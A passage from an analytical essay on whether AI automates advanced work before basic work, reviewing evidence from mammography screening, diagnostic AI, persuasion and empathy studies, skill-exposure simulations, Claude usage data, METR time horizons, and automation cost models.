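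*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports that the only randomized evidence of higher detection comes from one country and one AI system. In its pooled results for AI working alone, the software gave a higher risk score to an exam with cancer than to one without 89 percent of the time on average. But the plausible range for a new program is 73 to 96 percent, so a hospital has to test a system on its own patients first. The review concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

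England is now collecting evidence on a larger scale, in a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *Britain Launches Large-Scale AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and that if the trial succeeds, the NHS may let one radiologist instead of two read some of them.

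### Rare diseases and Microsoft's simulated patients

A screening system answers one narrow question, and its developers can train it on enormous numbers of old exams. Rare diseases offer few examples, and general AI models have done much worse on them. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues gave 50 difficult cases to radiologists, trainees and general models. The radiologists got 83 percent right, the trainees 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Within months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the best model score to 51 percent, and newer models may well do better. The cases are far harder than a normal day's work, so the scores understate how useful a model would be on common findings. But the test was also easier than real work in one way, because each case came ready for diagnosis, whereas a radiologist may have to page through hundreds of images to find the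 one that matters.

General models are much stronger when the evidence is in words. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a system called MAI-DxO on October 22, 2026, alongside a paper in *Science*. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system works through a case in steps. A simulated panel of experts first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam. It then orders tests, considers the results, revises its suspicions, and orders more tests if needed. Older medical models usually received all the facts at once, so they didn't have to decide what to find out.

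*"Better Than Doctors"* (Park, 2026) reports that the AI system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 22 percent for general physicians working from memory and 36 percent for those who could use textbooks and web searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

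Looking things up raised the doctors' score by more than half. They also worked alone. Syzov (2026) notes in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases* that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, but the study didn't include them. The 47-point gap is therefore between AI and a single generalist. Syzov adds that much of the AI's improvement came from better underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that Microsoft's panel contributed a further gain. If so, newer general models will probably raise the AI's score again without any new medical design.

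The simulation also had two of the three features that make work easier for AI. The patients were case records, so somebody had already noticed and described the rash or swelling, and each case had one accepted diagnosis against which to check the answer. A family doctor more often sees people who leave out the important symptom, have two illnesses at once, or get better before anyone learns what was wrong. We can't tell from the results how patients would fare, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also cautions. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

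Screening therefore has the firmer evidence, although the diagnostic result is more striking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates tasks where AI flags something in an image from tasks where a doctor must combine scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomized trials.

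### Conversation and persuasion

Dealing with people involves several kinds of work, and AI has made very uneven progress on them. A doctor may hold a conversation, persuade a patient to take a medicine, comfort someone, be physically present at the bedside, and have the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the result. People often expect this part of advanced work to be safe from automation even if AI can read images and reason about cases, and Frey and Osborne assumed the same in their 2017 scores.

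Conversation by itself now offers little protection against automation. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters decided whom to hire in all three groups. Compared with applicants interviewed by a human, those interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers, were 18 percent more likely to start a job, and were 17 percent more likely to still be there after 30 days.

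An interviewer for entry-level jobs asks similar questions thousands of times, and the employer can check the result by seeing who stays. Interviews for a chief executive have neither advantage, so the experiment shows only that AI can conduct a standard interview. The AI took over the recruiter's conversation, but a person still made the hiring decision.

Persuasion was one of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks, yet AI does well at it in short online debates. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 Americans with either another person or GPT-4 to debate social and political questions. Some of the opponents, human and AI, received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would move toward its side by 81 percent compared with a human opponent.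 This means that when GPT-4 and people weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without the personal facts, the difference between GPT-4 and people was too small to distinguish from chance.

The human opponents were ordinary participants, and a skilled salesperson or trial lawyer might have done better. Nobody had money or a long relationship at stake. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that only a human can change someone's mind. Most of the participants who debated GPT-4 even guessed correctly that their opponent was an AI.

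### What people ask AI to do for them

AI use differs sharply across types of interpersonal work. Steele and Cruz also sorted their August 2025 Claude queries by work activity. People used Claude heavily for advising and teaching, and they more often asked for help with this work than handed it over. Claude and ChatGPT users rarely used either system to direct staff, negotiate, care for others, build teams or coordinate people's work.

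Steele and Cruz point out that the heavy use of Claude for teaching and advising counts against the old assumption that machines would be of little use in interpersonal jobs. They suggest that teachers and consultants may be saving time on preparation so that they can spend more of it with people. That would be augmentation in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic also counts a query as augmentation when the user asks Claude to explain something. A student who learns algebra from Claude at home would therefore appear as augmented teaching, although Claude is doing a tutor's work and no tutor is involved. The label describes how the user uses the answer, so it doesn't indicate whether a tutor lost a paying student.

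The figures for negotiating and managing may be low because much of this work happens in meetings and phone calls, so it would leave few traces in a chatbot's records even if AI could do it well. The figures also fit Steele and Cruz's interpretation that people have a natural advantage in this work. The published ChatGPT data had no figures for coordinating people or building teams, so Steele and Cruz used the figure for guiding subordinates instead. The data also predate the agents of 2026, which can carry out longer assignments.

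Authority probably explains more of the gap than social skill does. A chatbot can suggest a counteroffer, but a negotiator also has to commit the company to a price. A manager can ask Claude how to tell an employee about a poor review, but the review matters to the employee because the manager can affect their pay. If companies gave AI agents the power to approve contracts or assign work, usage could rise even if the agents' social skills didn't improve.

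### Care, presence and responsibility

The case for needing a human being is stronger in care. Trials of AI there are promising, but they don't compare it with care from people. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

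News reports often quoted a 51 percent fall in depression symptoms for Therabot's users. That figure includes the improvement that people on the waiting list also had, so the gap of 3.5 points, still a substantial effect, is the better estimate of what the chatbot added. Participants used the chatbot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rate theirs with a therapist. But staff monitored the messages and could step in during a crisis. The result supports offering Therabot to people who would otherwise get no treatment. No group in the trial saw a human therapist, so the trial can't show whether Therabot could replace one.

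The need for physical presence also makes work hard to automate, for a reason closer to the cook's case than the negotiator's. A nursing assistant who washes a patient and an interventional radiologist who guides a needle into a lump both work on a body that moves and reacts. A better chatbot doesn't help with either task. The nursing assistant may need only weeks of training and the radiologist needs well over a decade, so physical presence protects jobs from automation across the whole skill range.

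Who is responsible for reading an exam depends more on rules than on ability. In MASAI, a radiologist read even the exams that the AI rated as low risk, and the English trial has the same safeguard. A patient harmed by a missed cancer can complain about a doctor, and a regulator can take away the doctor's license. Software has no license, so a hospital that let it work alone would have to take the blame itself. Hospitals and lawmakers can change these arrangements, and the Spanish results give them a reason to consider doing so for low-risk exams. Until they do, a person will still do the final reading, no matter how accurate the software becomes.

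### Will people keep preferring people?

Many people who expect interpersonal work to last base that view more on what customers want than on what AI can't do. They argue that even if a machine could say all the right words, we would still pay for a human, because part of what we value is that somebody chose to spend time on us.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for this in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy*. In nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people described an emotional experience and received a supportive reply. AI had written the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Participants who believed this rated the replies as more empathic and supportive. Because only the stated author differed, better wording would not remove this preference. It was strongest for replies that expressed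 shared feeling and care, and weaker for those that mainly showed understanding.

In two studies, however, most people with something practical at stake accepted AI. When Jabarian and Henkel's applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent picked the AI. About 5 percent of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, far fewer than surveys about attitudes to AI might suggest. In the Scottish screening study, only 93 of 17,421 women, or 0.5 percent, opted out. That is weaker evidence, because radiologists still examined the women's images.

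These findings are compatible if the preference depends on what a person wants from the encounter. A job applicant wants a fair interview at a convenient hour, and a woman at a screening clinic wants an accurate result. Someone who has just lost a parent may want another person to know about it, and a machine can't provide that, however accurate it is. Most interpersonal jobs include both kinds of encounter. A family doctor renews prescriptions and sits with the dying, and patients might well accept software for the first but refuse it for the second.

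Price will matter too, and nobody in the experiments on empathy had to pay for a human reply. Many people who would rather see a therapist can't afford one or face a wait of months, so their choice may be between Therabot and nothing. People who prefer human contact also don't always get to decide, since employers choose how to interview applicants and health services choose who reads mammograms.

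Even if people always preferred human workers, skill level still would not predict which work AI will automate. That preference would protect hospice aides and nursery workers, who often have little formal training, at least as much as psychotherapists, and it would not protect a radiologist who reads scans and never meets the patient.

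## Whether AI fails more often on harder work

AI can drive taxis and read mammograms but struggles to cook an egg cake, so premise 2 is false if it means that AI can do all basic work before it can do any advanced work. A more careful version is only that AI fails more often as work gets harder. If that is right, professionals can have high exposure scores and still be fairly safe, because AI takes over the easy parts of their jobs and leaves them the hard ones.

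### A ceiling on difficulty

Auer, Köpfer and Švéda (2024) built this idea into a simulation of 711 US occupations in *The rise of generative AI*. For each occupation, O\*NET rates about 33 cognitive skills by importance, from 1 to 5, and by the level the job requires, from 0 to 6 in their data. For example, fast-food cooks need active listening at about level 3, chief executives at level 4 and judges at level 5. In the simulation, AI has a single capability level, $\kappa$, on the same scale as the required levels, and can perform every skill at or below $\kappa$ and none above it.

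Auer and colleagues also assume that AI can take over only work done at a computer. An occupation's exposure is then

$$\text{Exposure}_o(\kappa) = T_o \cdot \frac{\sum_s I_{o,s}\,A_{o,s}(\kappa)}{\sum_s I_{o,s}}$$

Here $T_o$ is the share of working time spent at a computer, which GPT-4 estimated from the occupation's task descriptions. $I_{o,s}$ is the importance of skill $s$, and $A_{o,s}$ is 1 if the skill's level is no higher than $\kappa$ and 0 otherwise.

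Suppose a doctor spends 40 percent of the day at a computer and needs three skills: complex problem solving (level 5, importance 5), writing (level 3, importance 3) and time management (level 2, importance 2). AI with a capability of 3 can handle writing and time management, which make up 5 of the 10 importance points. The doctor's exposure is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent.

Across all occupations, average exposure is 7 percent at low capability (level 2), 17 percent at moderate capability (level 3) and 36 percent at high capability (level 4). A footnote instead gives 7.3, 18.4 and 43.3 percent. For level 4, 36 percent is more plausible, because 43.3 percent is also the average share of time that people work at a computer, and the index reaches that maximum only when AI has every skill.

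When AI capability is low, exposure is about the same at every wage. This is because low-paid jobs require mostly low-level skills but involve little computer work, while well-paid jobs involve a lot of computer work at skill levels that AI can't reach. When AI capability is high, exposure is up to 45 percent in the best-paid quarter of workers and about 26 percent in the worst-paid quarter.

Those figures alone would make professionals look worse off, so Auer and colleagues divide each occupation's skills into core skills (the most important third) and side skills (the rest). The doctor's core skill is complex problem solving, which has no exposure at level 3, while the two side skills have an exposure of 40 percent. They treat exposure of side skills as help and exposure of core skills as a threat. For example, AI that can do bookkeeping saves a doctor some paperwork but could replace a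 bookkeeper.

At low capability, AI reaches almost no core skills and about 12 percent of side skills. At moderate capability, low-paid workers' core skills are about as exposed as their side skills, but in the best-paid quarter, exposure is only 5 percent for core skills, compared with 27 percent for side skills. At high capability, exposure in the worst-paid quarter is about 25 percent for both kinds of skill. In the best-paid quarter, it is 20 percent for core skills and 62 percent for side skills.

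This is probably the strongest case for the common claim, because it explains why lower-paid workers could lose more even though exposure rises with pay. But in the simulation, well-paid workers are protected only for a while. By level 4, their core skills are just 5 points less exposed than those of the lowest-paid quarter, and at level 5 their core exposure reaches about 60 percent. Low-paid workers can't reach that figure because they spend too little time at a computer.

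### The ceiling is an assumption

Auer and colleagues assumed, rather than observed, that AI would fail at high-level skills. Their conclusion that well-paid workers' core skills are safe follows from that assumption. Jobs usually require higher levels of the skills that matter most to them, and well-paid jobs require higher levels in general. Any limit on AI's skill level that starts low and rises will therefore reach the core skills of well-paid workers last.

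They acknowledge in a footnote that this is a simplification, because AI might become excellent at mathematics long before it can negotiate. They also tried letting AI do a quarter of social interaction, replacing O\*NET's skills with its abilities or work activities, and defining core skills as the top half or top fifth instead of the top third. The pattern held each time, but every variation kept the single ceiling, so none tested that assumption.

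The simulation also relies on level 4 in one skill being as hard for AI as level 4 in another. But each skill has its own scale. A psychiatrist's persuasion and an air traffic controller's listening are both rated 4, yet the ratings don't imply that AI will reach those two levels at the same time.

### Claude's success by years of schooling

Records of what AI gets right and wrong allow a more direct test. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) studied one week of Claude use in November 2025. Their sample included a million conversations from the Claude website and a million exchanges through its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each request, how long the work would take with and without AI, and whether Claude had succeeded.

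| Comparison | Easier work | Harder work |
|---|---|---|
| Success by schooling (website) | 70% (below high school) | 66% (college) |
| Success by type of request (website) | 78% (managing personal life) | 61% (developing software) |
| Success by length of task (API) | About 60% (under an hour) | About 45% (five hours or more) |
| Speed-up by schooling (website) | 9 times (high school) | 12 times (college) |

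Claude failed more often on harder work in all three comparisons of success, as premise 2 predicts. But the difference by schooling is small, with Claude failing on 30 percent of requests below high-school level and 34 percent of those at college level. When Claude succeeded, it sped up advanced work more. Multiplying the speed-up by the success rate gives about 7.9 for college-level requests and at most about 6.3 for high-school-level ones, assuming that no more than 70 percent of the latter succeed. Appel and colleagues likewise found that complex tasks still had an advantage after accounting for failures.

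The true gap may be larger than the small one measured. Claude judged its own success, and if it overlooks its mistakes more often in advanced work, the true success rate at college level is lower than 66 percent. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and consider them accurate in direction only. Users also choose what to ask, so the data may leave out the hardest work. For example, a lawyer who expects Claude to botch a difficult contract may give it only the easy clauses.

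The years of schooling needed to read a request are also an imperfect measure of how hard it is to fulfill. A teenager can understand some mathematical problems that professionals have failed to solve for decades, while a simple question about a contract can look advanced because of its legal vocabulary.

An update by Anthropic (2026), using data from February 2026, examined how success varies with users' experience. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and 4 points after further adjusting for the Claude model, type of use and country. People may learn to use Claude better, or those who got poor results may have stopped using it. The user's experience is associated with about as large a difference in success as the step from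 below high school to college.

### Core work can come first

The conversations from November 2025 are also relevant to Auer and colleagues' prediction that AI reaches side skills before core skills. Appel and colleagues estimated "effective coverage," or how much of a worker's day Claude could perform successfully. They weighted each task by its success rate and by the time workers spend on it.

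Radiologists scored higher on effective coverage than the number of tasks Claude covered would suggest. Claude had high success rates on their two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and preparing reports, but it didn't cover their hands-on or administrative work. The success rate for interpreting images is somewhat doubtful, since the best general model of late 2025 got only about half of a set of hard radiology cases right. Some of the conversations could also have come from patients asking about their own scans. Still, the ceiling simulation predicts the opposite pattern for doctors, with administrative work automated first.

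Data entry keyers fit the prediction better. Claude covered only two of their nine tasks, but one of those, reading and entering data from documents, takes up more of their time than any other task. Microbiologists fit it too. Claude covered half of their tasks but not the one that takes the most time, which is hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

Appel and colleagues then estimated the schooling required for each task, using a program that had learned how task descriptions relate to workers' education. The estimates can differ sharply from the usual education in the occupation. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but searching for laws and court decisions relevant to a case was estimated to require 17.7 years because it resembles lawyers' work. The tasks people brought to Claude required 14.4 years on average, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks in the economy.

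If AI took over the covered tasks, the work left for people would require less schooling on average. Travel agents would no longer plan trips but would still print tickets and collect payments. Property managers would lose routine record-keeping but would still negotiate. Of these two jobs, only property management fits the idea that AI removes the easy parts of a job and leaves the hard ones. These calculations are based on what people ask Claude, and a conversation about planning a trip doesn't mean that a travel agent has lost the work.

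### Longer tasks and time horizons

Software tests avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the tasks and can check the results. The research organization METR measures difficulty by the time a task takes a human expert. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A simple form of the curve behind it is

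$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and $b$ equal to 1, the system would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 she expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to separate the strongest models.

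METR's results are good evidence that AI fails more often on longer software tasks, but longer tasks don't necessarily require more skill. They have more steps where something can go wrong. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its errors, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, even if every step is basic. Some short tasks require advanced skill, such as reading a medical scan, which may take a radiologist only minutes but takes a decade of training to learn.

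Even within software, tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose more steadily, so going from a time horizon of 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much larger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30.

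Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The speed of progress was more robust, as the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

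METR has tried to extend its measurements beyond ordinary programming. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to self-driving, computer use and other areas because AI's abilities were known to vary greatly between types of task. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

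Newsroom America connects this weakness to training. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the result. A program can't check in the same way whether a research direction is promising. This explanation depends on whether someone can verify the answer and has little to do with skill level, since both programming and philosophy can take years of study.

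In a broader test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at about 21 percent. The best agent still falls short on most projects, but a single score for all projects can't show whether those are the more advanced ones. The best score also rose so much in 13 months that current failures offer little lasting protection against automation.

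### Easy puzzles and a hard conjecture

Two results from the spring of 2026 are hard to explain by a single limit on how difficult a task AI can do. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals players have to work out by trial and error. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

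O\*NET rates the level of mathematics that mathematicians need at about 5. If AI reached the same level in every skill, a system that could do original mathematics at that level should have had little trouble with puzzles that need no training.

The internal model was newer than the systems that took the puzzle test in March, so it might have done better on that test. Also, one success at a hard task doesn't tell us how often AI fails at such tasks. OpenAI's model may have failed on many other open problems, and AI almost certainly fails more often on famous conjectures than on homework. But this supports only a narrower claim, that AI fails more often on harder mathematics than on easier mathematics. It doesn't explain why AI systems at about the same time couldn't solve puzzles that people without any mathematical training can solve.

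The gap did not last. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The gap in March was therefore not evidence that such puzzles would stay safe from AI. But premise 2 is about the order in which AI masters work, and AI produced original mathematics before it mastered these puzzles.

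### What German managers would give to AI

Employers' opinions also matter because employers decide whether to use AI or hire someone. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software and business services. Each manager imagined that the firm had a long-term need for more capacity in typical entry-level work.

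A randomly selected group of 730 managers read about standardized, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data and answering recurring customer questions. The other 705 read about tasks requiring professional judgment, contextual knowledge and independent problem solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. All the managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

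Managers' willingness to use AI averaged 3.21 for structured tasks. It was 0.54 points lower for complex tasks after adjusting for differences between firms and managers, and 0.49 points lower without those adjustments. On average, managers therefore leaned slightly toward using AI for structured tasks and slightly against it for complex ones. They rated the importance of having a person review the output at 4.32 out of 5 for structured tasks and 0.15 points higher for complex ones.

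Random assignment makes it likely that the descriptions caused the difference. But the type of task alone explained less than 4 percent of the variation in managers' willingness to use AI. Managers who used AI at least several times a week rated their willingness 0.39 points higher than other managers did, and each additional type of AI application in the firm was associated with a rating 0.26 points higher. These associations may have other causes, but they suggest some of the reluctance could fade as firms use AI more.

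Both descriptions in the experiment were of entry-level work, so Rost and Stephany varied how structured the tasks were and held career stage constant. A junior employee who handles unusual complaints can have the same schooling and pay as one who updates a database. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that advanced skills protect workers. Its result fits the 2003 distinction between routine and nonroutine work better than it fits a ranking by skill.

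The experiment also can't show whether AI would fail at the complex tasks. Managers answered a hypothetical question without having to consider wages, software costs or the quality of applicants. The complex description combined judgment, context and problem solving, so we can't tell which of them made managers hesitate.

### What counts as a complex task

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify experiments with a four-part definition of complexity, which makes it clearer how complexity differs from skill level. They answer each part as a yes-or-no question, and a task counts as complex if at least three answers are yes.

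Two of the questions have strict criteria. Knowledge counts only if it goes beyond the first few years of study or professional experience, and interdependence counts only if one failed part ruins the whole, as one faulty seal can destroy a rocket.

| Task in an experiment | Specialist knowledge | Unclear goal | Interdependent parts | Much context | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering technical support chats | No | No | No | Yes | Simple |
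| Programming a basic web server | Yes | No | No | No | Simple |
| Drafting contracts and legal memos | Yes | No | No | Yes | Simple |
| Product innovation and strategy in consulting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Complex |
| Business strategy for a small enterprise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complex |

Legal drafting is simple by this definition, although lawyers are in O\*NET's highest Job Zone. Planning strategy for a small business is complex even when it requires no specialist knowledge. Someone with little schooling who runs a market stall may therefore do more complex work than a law graduate drafting a standard contract.

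The complex tasks in the German experiment might not qualify as complex in the review's sense. They require contextual knowledge and probably have unclear standards of success, but entry-level employees can do them without advanced expertise, and the description doesn't mention closely dependent parts. They would therefore meet two of the criteria, one fewer than required. So the managers in the experiment responded to a smaller difference than the review's use of "complex" suggests.

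Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose their four questions on theoretical grounds, before looking at the results, and left open whether complexity determines how well AI does. More than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks, so there is much less evidence about complex ones. Their definition also fits the Erdős result poorly. A proof needs specialist knowledge, and one false step can ruin it, but its goal is clear. It would therefore count as simple unless one decided that it also required extensive background material. Counting yes answers gives the clear goal no more weight than any of the other three features, although the clear goal may be what allowed AI to succeed.

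### Difficulty within one kind of work and across kinds

Much of the disagreement about premise 2 comes from using "harder" in two ways. People use it to compare tasks within one kind of work. For example, a two-day programming project is harder than a ten-minute fix, and a rare disease is harder to recognize on a scan than a common one. People also use it to compare different kinds of work. They call mathematics harder than cooking because fewer people can do it and it takes longer to learn.

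There is good evidence that AI fails more often on harder work within software, where success falls as tasks get longer, at least for tasks over half an hour. The same is probably true within most other kinds of work, since a harder case often includes everything in an easier one and adds something. The evidence is weaker across kinds of work. The schooling a task required made only a 4-point difference to Claude's success, and AI disproved a famous conjecture at about the time it was failing at puzzles.

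One could repair the ceiling simulation by replacing the single capability $\kappa$ with a separate one for each skill:

$$A_{o,s} = 1 \quad \text{if } L_{o,s} \le \kappa_s$$

If AI's ceiling were 5.5 in mathematics and 3 in negotiation, it could perform the core skill of a job that needs level 5 mathematics but not of one that needs level 4 negotiation. Knowing which job is more advanced would then help little without knowing AI's ceiling in each skill. The repaired version would also no longer guarantee that well-paid workers' core skills stay safe longest, because AI might reach a high level first in the skills those workers are paid for.

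The two meanings of "harder" lead to different career advice. A programmer who takes on longer and less clearly specified projects is probably moving toward work that AI does less reliably, though that may not stay true for long. A plumber who retrains as a programmer is moving toward work that AI already does well, even if the new job requires more years of study.

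## From exposure to job loss

AI already does much of a programmer's work, but that alone isn't enough to predict whether programmers will lose their jobs. Premise 4 of the common claim, that what AI can do predicts which jobs disappear, leaves out several other factors. Workers or employers have to start using AI for the task, and the AI has to cost less than the person. The remaining tasks may take more or less expertise than the old job did, and customers may buy more of the product once it is cheaper. For some work, the law also requires a person to sign off on the result.

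### Who uses AI for exposed tasks

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measured adoption with a national survey of American workers. Each person saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation, picked the ones they regularly did, and said which of those they used generative AI for. Depending on the score, the older exposure measures explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations, and between 7 and 44 percent of the differences between tasks.

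Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than would be expected from their exposure scores. Bick and colleagues think this is because some have modest technology skills and others are restricted by privacy and compliance rules. Use is higher than expected in jobs with a lot of autonomy, and highest in management, business, finance and computing, so adoption tends to be higher in advanced work. But a survey of workers can't count jobs that employers have already automated, so low use among clerks is weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

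In most occupations, fewer than half of the workers use generative AI. AI may therefore have changed one person's job while someone with the same job title and exposure score still works as they did in 2022.

The survey also raises doubts about measures built from chatbot records, including Anthropic's observed exposure. Bick and colleagues compared their results with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. A program that sorts conversations into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy up a brief, the program may file the request under editing written materials. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are filed under that task, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. Usage-based scores for some occupations may therefore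 include work that people in other occupations are doing.

### Whether automation pays

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) works out when a firm would save money by automating visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading scans. It begins with a hypothetical bakery that has five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking for spoiled ingredients makes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

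Their cost figures also show roughly how large the bakery would have to be. They assume that a system lasts five years and that money loses 5 percent of its value for each year the firm has to wait for it. Leaving out data and computing, automation pays if

$$F + \sum_{t=0}^{4}\frac{M}{1.05^{t}} \;<\; \sum_{t=0}^{4}\frac{n\,w\,v}{1.05^{t}}$$

Here $F$ is the cost of building the system, $M$ is yearly maintenance, $n$ is the number of workers, $w$ is the yearly cost of employing one worker, and $v$ is the task's share of the job. In the cheapest case the study considers, $F$ is $165,000 and $M$ is $122,840. With benefits, a baker costs about $69,600 a year, so the bakery would need about 38 bakers to break even. At the study's standard costs of $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, it would need about 150 bakers, even if the data and computing were free.

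Svanberg and colleagues found that US businesses outside farming would save money by automating 23 percent of their vision work, measured by what they pay people to do it. Vision tasks account for only 1.6 percent of all pay in those businesses, so the tasks worth automating account for about 0.4 percent. Even at the lowest system costs, the share of vision work worth automating rises only to 49 percent, because many firms have too few people doing the same task for automation to save money.

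Employers have a financial reason to automate advanced work before basic work. If two tasks take equally long and their software costs the same, an employer saves more by automating the one better-paid workers do. In the bakery example, low pay helps protect the baker's job even if a machine could judge the ingredients. The number of workers also matters, because a supermarket chain can spread the cost of one system over thousands of low-paid cashiers.

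The estimates are for vision systems that each firm pays to adapt to its own task, at 2023 prices. A firm that uses a chatbot shares the cost of a general model with millions of other customers, so the 23 percent figure is a poor guide to automating writing, coding or customer service. Svanberg and colleagues expected shared services to speed up automation by spreading the cost in this way.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, models firms that can choose to automate just part of a task. Accuracy becomes more expensive as a system gets closer to perfect. Suppose that cutting a system's error rate from 20 to 10 percent costs $50,000 and saves $80,000 of labor, while cutting it from 10 to 1 percent costs $500,000 and saves another $60,000. The firm should stop at 10 percent and keep some people to handle the cases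 the system can't resolve.

In this model, a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of what it pays for vision tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation. The two studies model the decision differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that vision systems have become less cost-effective. The share worth automating rises sharply if all firms can use one system. Li and colleagues conclude that dividing tasks between people and AI will often remain the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Exposed tasks are therefore less likely to disappear from jobs altogether, but a firm that needs people for only a fifth of a task may still need fewer people.

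### Which tasks the machine takes over

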